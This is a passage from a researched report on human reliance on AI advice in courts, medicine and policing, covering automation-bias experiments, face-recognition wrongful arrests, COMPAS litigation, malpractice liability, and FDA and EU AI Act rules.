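Xavier Rodriguez, a judge in Texas, also wrote his opinion in a case before running the evidence through AI to compare the results, according to a blog post by the security company JetStream. As in the decide-first experiments described earlier, a judge who decides first can see where the model's answer differs from their own. An appeals court still questioned the practice in a footnote in February 2026.

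Other rules differ in how much they allow. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, advises against using chatbots for legal research and analysis but accepts them for tasks such as summarising text. In July 2025, California told its state courts to either ban generative AI or adopt a policy on its use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the American federal courts issued interim guidance the same month, which permits "use of and experimentation with AI tools" and recommends considering whether to disclose that use. A judge can follow this recommendation and still decide not to disclose, so the parties may never learn that a model helped to write the ruling.

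It is unclear how many judges use these tools. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of 563 respondents from 96 countries had used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, and usage has probably changed since then.

### Models and judges decide the same cases

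In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The issue on appeal was whether a conviction required that he had directed his aid specifically at the crimes.

The case came in four versions. The judges read either a precedent that supported the conviction or one that pointed towards reversing it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, or one who showed no remorse and mocked the court. His character had no bearing on the legal issue. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times, and 91 law students had also taken part in an earlier study. The published differences between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

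| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent for reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent and not to the defendant's character, while the judges responded to character and not to precedent. Overall, the judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant in 93% of cases and of the sympathetic one in 56%.

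The result for the judges is fragile because, going by the rates, only eight of the 31 reversed the conviction, six of them in the first row. Three of the eight had written reasons for upholding it, so they seem to have chosen the wrong option by accident. At least one of those three must be in the first row. The judges also had only about an hour. GPT-4o could not process the full documents, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Its 25 runs show how much one model's decisions vary and can't be used to estimate how 25 different judges would decide.

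In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided before. A badly injured passenger's losses for pain and disfigurement came to $750,000. Under Nebraska law the driver owed all of it, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

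Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest were set in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

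But some of the judges' "errors" may have been lawful. South Dakota's test lets a court weigh several connections, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. Averaged across the versions, judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's fixed rule and 45% under South Dakota's looser one. Much of the gap between judges and GPT-5 therefore comes from South Dakota's test, where the right answer is disputed.

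The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They chose Kansas law in 31% of cases, though it was the expected answer in 46%. Whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic made no significant difference overall.

### Is the more consistent judge the better one?

Legal scholars call a judge who sticks to rules and precedent a formalist, and one who also weighs the consequences and fairness of a decision a realist. For a formalist, GPT-5 did what a judge should do, because it gave two people with the same legal claim the same answer, however likeable they were. If judges are lenient towards a remorseful defendant for reasons the law excludes, they also treat a defendant who makes a bad impression worse, for equally irrelevant reasons.

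A realist would reply that no legislature can foresee every case, and that judges keep the law tolerable by departing from it when following it would be unjust. Posner and Saran lean towards this view. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it was better than the judges must also think students are better than judges. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may well be better at applying a precedent to a written case and still be worse at the rest of a judge's job. Experience did not help the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city predict misconduct either.

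A judge's instructions can also change how a model decides. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, while the people balanced the two. A judge who asks a model for "the legally correct result" may therefore get a draft that doesn't mention the hardship the result would cause, and she would need to consider that herself.

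A model that answers consistently may still disagree with other models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident, but GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer only half the time. The gap can be wider where the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which models advised on whether to break a contract for a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. If two judges in one courthouse used different models, the outcome of a case could depend on which model its judge used.

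Newer models may be less rigid. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests whether a model's ruling is closest to a well-reasoned answer, an overly rigid one or one with no proper legal basis. GPT-5.6's rulings were closest to the well-reasoned answer in 94% of cases and to the rigid one in 5%. Rulings by Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, were closest to the well-reasoned answer in 55% of cases, the rigid one in 15% and the one with no proper legal basis in 30%. Strong results on written cases may not carry over to every judicial task, and an older language model was less accurate than the judge on the Dane County bail data.

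The experiments compared judges working alone with AI working alone, so they don't show how a model's draft would change a judge's ruling. The draft might stop her from favouring a likeable defendant, or it might lead her not to make an exception that the law allowed.

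## Which safeguards improve reliance on AI advice?

Hospitals, police forces and courts can't prevent every mistake in the software they use, but they can change how staff receive its advice. They can explain the output, ask for a human judgment first, attach a warning, withhold some of the advice, or make rules about what must happen before anyone acts on it. Laws that require human oversight rely on people being able to catch the errors. Most experiments on these safeguards have tested doctors. The evidence on police consists mainly of written rules and cases in which officers broke them.

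### Do explanations expose bad advice?

An explanation should let a person check the software's reasoning as well as its answer. If a program diagnoses pneumonia because of something outside the lungs, a doctor who can see this has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. American regulators had already called for such explanations when *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

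The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

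| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by about 2 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point worsening to a 7.2-point improvement, so they may have undone more than half of the damage or none of it. A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used but not what it inferred from them, so a clinician may not realise that a bright patch over the bones means the model is estimating the patient's age.

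Heat maps may add little to good AI advice. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also got a heat map, but this further gain could be due to chance.

Written explanations from a language model made lay people in the dermatology study defer more to the software, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate the quality of the explanations. When the software was right, poor written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than poor heat maps did, which suggests that people were persuaded more by being given a fluent text than by its content. Zewe reports that the physicians in that study did best with a prediction and no explanation.

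The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is the main evidence in favour of explanations. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer, which had little or no explanation. But GPT-4's own diagnoses were also more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step (80% compared with 75%). The advantage over the standard answer remained after the researchers adjusted for this. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where the format could have made the most difference.

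### Eight judges and facts that were not true

A tool can also explain a score by showing how it would change if one fact were different. For example, a formula might recommend supervision for a defendant who missed two court dates, with an explanation showing that it would have recommended unconditional release if he had missed only one. A judge who learns that he missed one date because he was in hospital could take that into account.

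Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting state judges who already used the PSA to think aloud as they decided whether to release invented defendants. The judges first saw the usual report, then a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation.

At first, the judges thought these changes were real. One thought that a defendant's two missed court dates had become one, and others could not see how his record could have become both better and worse. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they still did not use it.

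Yacoby and colleagues suspect that judges ignored the explanations because of their legal training. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if he had a different past. Ignoring the explanations may not have been a mistake. The study had no correct decisions to compare with, and a judge who has no reason to doubt a recorded fact learns nothing new about the defendant from how much weight the formula gives it. One judge did see a use for the explanations, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change in the record would raise doubts about the tool.

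The judges' initial misunderstanding is more worrying than their later indifference, because in a real court, a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone as a result.

### Deciding first and seeing the advice second

A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's answer has something to compare that answer with, but whether this order helps depends on how often the software is right. In the dermatology study, both lay people and physicians did worse on the images with wrong advice if they saw the advice first, although the order did not significantly affect the physicians' overall accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the model was usually right, physicians who saw its advice first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first, but not significantly better overall. Spitzer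 and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had.

Suppose that seeing the advice first, rather than deciding first, gives doctors 4 more correct answers per 100 cases when the software is right and 16 fewer per 100 when it is wrong. The two orders are then equally good if the software is right 80% of the time. Doctors should see the advice first if the software is more accurate than that, and decide first if it is less accurate.

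Deciding first also takes time. Everett's physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants, all in the decide-first group, had not followed the instructions in at least one case. Without them the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant, but leaving people out after randomisation can bias a comparison. Even one extra minute would be a lot for the breast radiologists described earlier, who spent less than three minutes on each patient. They might enter a quick guess to reveal the software's answer, which would defeat the purpose of deciding first.

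People sometimes abandon a good judgment even when they make it before seeing the AI's advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or reoffend, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's answer worse in about a third of those cases.

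### Warnings and traffic lights

A warning can include a tool's general error rate or the likelihood that the tool is wrong in the present case. Qazi's group, which had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice in an earlier trial, tested both kinds of information together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

In a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with training in language models diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy,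 orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three models were completely confident.

Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they got both warnings, the trial can't show which one helped.

It is also unclear whether the warnings discouraged physicians from following correct advice, because the main score averages the cases with right and wrong advice. With a gain of 7.6 points, scores could have risen by 15.2 points on the three cases with errors and stayed the same on the other three. They could also have risen by 20 points on the cases with errors and fallen by 4.8 on the rest. If the second possibility is correct and the advice is wrong in only one case in ten, the warnings would lower the average score by about 2.3 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4.8).

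The light may also work less well on a language model's own mistakes than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated the advice, and language models share much of their training material. If all three make the same mistake, the physician could see a green light on wrong advice.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Software can withhold doubtful advice instead of warning people about it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of breathing failure. The researchers chose 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. Some clinicians saw these predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table shows the results for these diagnoses only.

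| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False positives | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| False negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more disease than they had without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments, about 35% in relative terms, was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which the software still showed a prediction.

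The comparison with unaided work is imperfect because every clinician did the cases without AI first and may have become tired or more practised by the later cases. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong, whereas a hospital's system would have to estimate this, so it would withhold some correct advice and show some incorrect advice.

Noti and Chen built a system that makes such estimates. Each of their 1,096 online participants judged the risk of 50 defendants. After each first estimate, a program predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the participant's, and showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that it was. They had trained the program on 6,250 earlier human estimates. It gave advice in 37% of cases, and its decision whether to advise was right 74% of the time.

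People who got this selective advice were more accurate than those who got advice on every case, and about as accurate as the algorithm alone. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they switched to the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always got advice. This is partly because the program chose more useful moments to give advice, but people also followed advice more when it came rarely and at random. People who always got advice also began to imitate the algorithm. It never rated anyone's risk as zero, and they almost stopped doing so too, even though people without advice had been unusually accurate when they gave a rating of zero.

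Selective advice changed the balance of errors here as well. Compared with constant advice, it cut false positives from 38% to 23% among defendants who kept to their release terms, but raised false negatives from 42% to 51% among those who did not. If 300 of 1,000 defendants break their terms, about 106 fewer people would be wrongly rated high risk and 29 more wrongly rated low risk. By the threshold rule, this is an improvement only if a false negative is less than about 3.7 times as bad as a false positive. The participants were not judges. All the defendants had been released, so the results may not hold for people whom judges usually detain.

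### A face match is only a lead

Police forces rely mainly on rules. In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested after a false face recognition match. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo lineup. Before putting someone found by a face search into a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

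The restriction on lineups fills a gap in weaker policies. Detroit adopted a rule in 2019 that a face search match was only an investigative lead. In February 2023 its officers nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A face search had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph from a lineup. A detective could regard the victim's choice as the additional evidence required by the 2019 rule, even though a witness can mistake a lookalike for the culprit. Phone records or fingerprints would be a better check because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

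Similar rules have failed elsewhere because nobody checked whether officers followed them. Most of the departments that the Washington Post could assess had broken their own rules. A supervisor can't enforce such a rule if the police report leaves out the search, and a judge can't if the warrant application leaves it out. It's also easy to lose track of who is responsible when one agency runs the search and another makes the arrest, as in Robert Dillon's case in Florida. Courts have the same problem with their own staff. An intern in Judge Neals's chambers used ChatGPT even though the chambers banned it.

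Detroit's agreement is stronger because it requires an audit and allows a court to act on violations. It is hard to measure whether the agreement prevents wrongful arrests, since only a few in the city had become public before it took effect. A more useful measure would be the share of arrests following a face search in which the case file contains independent evidence obtained before the arrest.

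### Auditing agreement as well as overrides

Many organisations examine only decisions that depart from the software's advice. Kentucky's judges, for example, had to give a reason for requiring money bail against the recommendation but not for following it. This makes agreement the easier choice. It also hides over-reliance, because nobody examines the cases where a person followed wrong advice. One judge in Yacoby's study said trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations so that its effectiveness could be assessed. A low override rate in that court would be weak evidence that judges agreed with the tool.

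A better audit would also sample cases in which the person followed the advice. It would record the person's first judgment, the advice, the final decision and, where possible, the outcome. Such audits need many cases when errors are rare. If doctors accept five of a program's errors per 1,000 patients, a reviewer who checks 200 random cases would find one on average and would have a 37% chance of finding none.

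Outcome monitoring can also miss errors if the advice influences how people record the outcome, as sepsis alerts can. A hospital can reduce this problem by running the software without showing clinicians its advice for a random share of patients, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. Courts also face the problem of selective labels. Giving judges the score in a random half of cases, as Dane County did, lets courts fairly compare the outcomes they can observe.

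Penda's clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved after coaching and comparisons with colleagues, which suggests that monitoring changes behaviour when staff hear the results. But this feedback encouraged clinicians to accept advice, so it might do harm if the warnings were often wrong.

### Prepared cases and ordinary work

Almost all the experiments on these remedies measured accuracy on written cases or images in a single session. None shows whether doctors still look at a coloured light after six months, or whether patients recover better. Effects found in a small test can also disappear outside it. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes non-AI prompts in electronic health records that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older people with diabetes. A pilot in two clinics found an improvement of about 5 percentage points, but the full trial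 found no effect.

The experiments also contain far more wrong advice than most working tools would give, which favours remedies that make people suspicious. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people made 2.6 errors per 100 cases by following wrong advice and corrected 7.1 of their own by following good advice. A remedy that halved the errors from wrong advice would prevent 1.3 errors per 100 cases. If it also made people reject a fifth of the good advice they now accept, they would lose 1.4 correct answers and do slightly worse overall.

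## What can an affected person find out, challenge or recover?

When the safeguards fail, the person harmed has to discover that software played a part, show that its output was unreliable, and persuade a court that someone should pay. American law offers more help against a false face match than against a risk score or a diagnosis, but that help usually comes only after the person has been jailed.

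### Finding out that software was used

Police can describe an identification made by software without mentioning the software. *Digital Parallel Construction*, in Criminal Legal News, gives this example: "Upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation, officers identified the suspect vehicle." A defence lawyer who reads this has no reason to ask which program made the identification or what else it returned.

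A few states require disclosure. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.070* requires agencies to tell a defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial" that they used face recognition on him, and to keep records that auditors can check. Maryland has required more since 1 October 2024. Under Maryland General Assembly's *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), prosecutors must name each system and database and hand over all results "that led to further investigative action". EDRM's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026) explains that they must disclose the search even if the defence doesn't ask.

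If a search returns 70 faces and detectives pursue one, prosecutors could argue that the wording about results requires them to disclose only that one to the defence. The other 69 would help the defendant most, because they show how many people resembled the culprit.

Prosecutors also have an older constitutional duty, from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to disclose evidence that favours the defence and could affect the outcome. A Maryland defendant named Johnson relied on this duty before the new statute took effect. His lawyer asked for the evidence in early 2023, and a detective received an email about the face search in February 2023. Prosecutors revealed the search on 12 February 2024, eight days before trial, and claimed that Johnson was its only result, according to the Maryland Judiciary's published opinion. In August 2025 an appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong not to dismiss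 the case, as the Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025) reports.

Most states have no such statute. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* counted 15 states with any limit on police face recognition in 2024, two of which banned its use only with body cameras. Even a duty to disclose before trial may come too late for a jailed defendant who accepts a plea offer in the first few weeks.

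Early disclosure of AI use can affect a case at once. In November 2026 an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drink-driving suspect after learning that an officer had used AI to help write the arrest report (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). AI help with the writing doesn't make the facts in a report false, so releasing suspects on that basis could also free people whom police had good reason to arrest.

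Patients often have no specific right to be told that AI was used. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis. California requires a notice on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them, even briefly.

### Challenging the warrant

A judge who signs a warrant usually knows only what the officer has written. American courts therefore let people challenge a warrant by showing that the officer made false statements or left out facts, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then strikes out the false statements, adds the missing facts, and asks whether the application would still have shown probable cause. A defendant can use this test to get evidence excluded, and an innocent person can use it to sue.

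A defendant named Tolbert has challenged a search warrant in Ohio. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by criminal defence lawyers and others, says the detective had been warned that a face search result was only a lead. But his warrant application said that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. It didn't mention face recognition or say that the search had produced photographs of several people. The trial judge threw out the warrant. An appeals court reversed that decision because the judge had not made the findings the legal test requires, and in January 2026 the judge threw the warrant out again, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. When the NACDL brief was written in April 2026, the dispute was back before an appeals court.

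Under Maryland's simpler rule, a face match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and police must support it with "additional, independently obtained evidence", according to the Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A defendant there can win a challenge without proving what the officer knew or intended. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a survey of the law, finds that few states regulate face recognition in criminal investigations.

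### Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit

Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him through face recognition. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. He also saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

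Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated an already clearly established right. The defence often helps officers who use new technology, because no earlier case has the same facts. Meredith rejected it at this stage. He seems to have treated the case as the old problem of an arrest without enough evidence, which needed no precedent about face recognition.

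Osorio has not won yet, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Osorio must still prove that Kilmer had no other evidence and that he knowingly or recklessly withheld how weak the match was. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. Other judges may follow the ruling but don't have to.

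The complaint adds that Florence's policy treats a match only as a lead. That may help to show recklessness, but breaking a department's rule does not by itself violate the Constitution. A sample policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) is worded to rule out lawsuits based on it, stating that a violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges".

### How little corroboration is enough?

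Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, lost a similar lawsuit in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in August 2025. *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025) describes a face search that returned 73 candidates. The image searched was a low-quality still of a woman whose hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. An investigator picked Woodruff, two colleagues approved his choice, and the victim then chose her from a lineup that used an eight-year-old photograph of her.

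A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved Detective LaShauntia Oliver's warrant application. When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that she had the wrong woman, but she said she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff was released that evening and then went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

The court called the arrest "troubling" but gave judgment for Detective Oliver. Woodruff argued that a short drive to her house would have cleared her, but a court reviewing a warrant asks whether the written application was sufficient, not whether the detective could have done more. Oliver had also seen a record of a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, but could see none on the woman in the video. The court thought that leaving this out of the application was at most careless, since the tattoo might have been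 small, faded or out of view.

The main difference from Osorio's case is that the victim picked Woodruff from a lineup. That may have added little evidence, because a face search puts a lookalike in the lineup. The ACLU made a related argument to the court, but Woodruff's lawyers said they were not adopting it, so the judge left open whether the face search had tainted the lineup. Until a higher court decides that question, an officer who follows a false match with a lineup is better protected from a lawsuit than one who does nothing more, even if the lineup makes a wrongful arrest only slightly less likely.

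Compensation for wrongful arrest varies. Robert Williams settled with Detroit for $300,000, while Woodruff had sought $25 million, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*. Clearing one's name can also be expensive. It cost an innocent man called "Nick" $45,000, according to Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). A court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to erase his case, but a police report survived. Leftover records matter because an old arrest photograph can lead to another false match, as happened to Alvi Choudhury in England.

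### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

A defendant cannot use an alibi to contest a risk score, because the score estimates whether he will commit a crime in the future. He can only question the facts that went into the score or the way the formula weighs them.

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial tool whose error rates by race ProPublica criticized, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

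Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, for three reasons. The company kept the formula secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The score described how groups of similar people behaved, so he was not sentenced as an individual. The formula also took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could correct the public records and his own questionnaire answers, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using sex made the tool more accurate. But it ruled that a score cannot decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies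 suggest the tool rates minority offenders as too risky, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that such tools need regular checking. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Critics reply that a judge can't tell from the warnings how sceptical to be. Suppose a defendant scores 8 out of 10, and the report includes a warning that the tool may score people like him too high. The judge can't tell whether a fairer score would be 7 or 3, and she can't recalculate it to find out. A defendant can show that the formula used a wrong conviction date, but not that it gave too much weight to a correct one.

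If the COMPAS formula were published, a lawyer could check whether someone had added up the points correctly, but not how often people with that score reoffend. A local validation study could measure that even if the formula stayed secret. The court's weakest choice was therefore to let judges use COMPAS before Wisconsin had done such a study.

### When a doctor follows bad advice or rejects good advice

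Malpractice law generally compares a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done, and software advice does not replace that standard. The patient must show that the doctor fell below it and that the lapse caused the injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who follow or reject AI recommendations. A doctor who harms a patient by giving an unusual dose that the software recommended is likely to be liable. A doctor who ignores a correct recommendation for an unusual dose and gives the usual one is probably not liable, even though the patient would have done better with the recommended dose.

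The law therefore makes it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes the advice that would have improved their decisions. This could change if consulting the software becomes part of ordinary care, because a doctor who ignored it would then fall below the legal standard.

Jurors may apply the standard differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. Lay people seem less hostile to following unusual advice than the legal analysis assumes.

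In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If an AI had found the bleed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms or missed disease.

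These participants read short summaries alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The difference between the groups still gives radiologists a reason to worry about overruling a flag. If they accept doubtful flags to protect themselves, patients will have more needless scans and biopsies, which few sue over.

### Which medical software does the FDA check?

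The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some diagnostic software as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
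- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A fracture detector fails the first condition, so it is a device, but a program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline and shows its sources may meet all four.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a medical device, partly because of automation bias. It relaxed this policy in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

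The fourth condition requires only that a clinician be able to check the advice, whether or not she does. Doctors in Qazi's experiments could have checked ChatGPT's errors against ordinary references, but the errors still lowered their scores. Whether a tool is regulated also affects what a patient can learn later, because makers of regulated devices must report serious injuries to the FDA, creating a public record that doesn't exist for unregulated software.

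### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act covers most of the uses described here. AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case is classed as high risk, as are several police uses, including face searches and assessments of who may offend or become a victim. Diagnostic software is usually high risk too, because it is part of a medical device that needs outside approval. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

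Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. Hospitals, police forces and courts must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Two qualified people must separately confirm a face identification before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

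Requiring awareness is a modest demand, and it may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had trained for it, but planted errors still misled them. A second confirmation may not help much either, because the second person sees the same resemblance as the first. In Woodruff's case, two colleagues approved the match.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

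Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include police and court tools, such as risk scores for defendants, but not most diagnostic devices. A patient with a missed fracture would have to rely on medical and data protection law instead. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it is probably of little use before December 2027.

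### Does a human signature protect everyone else?

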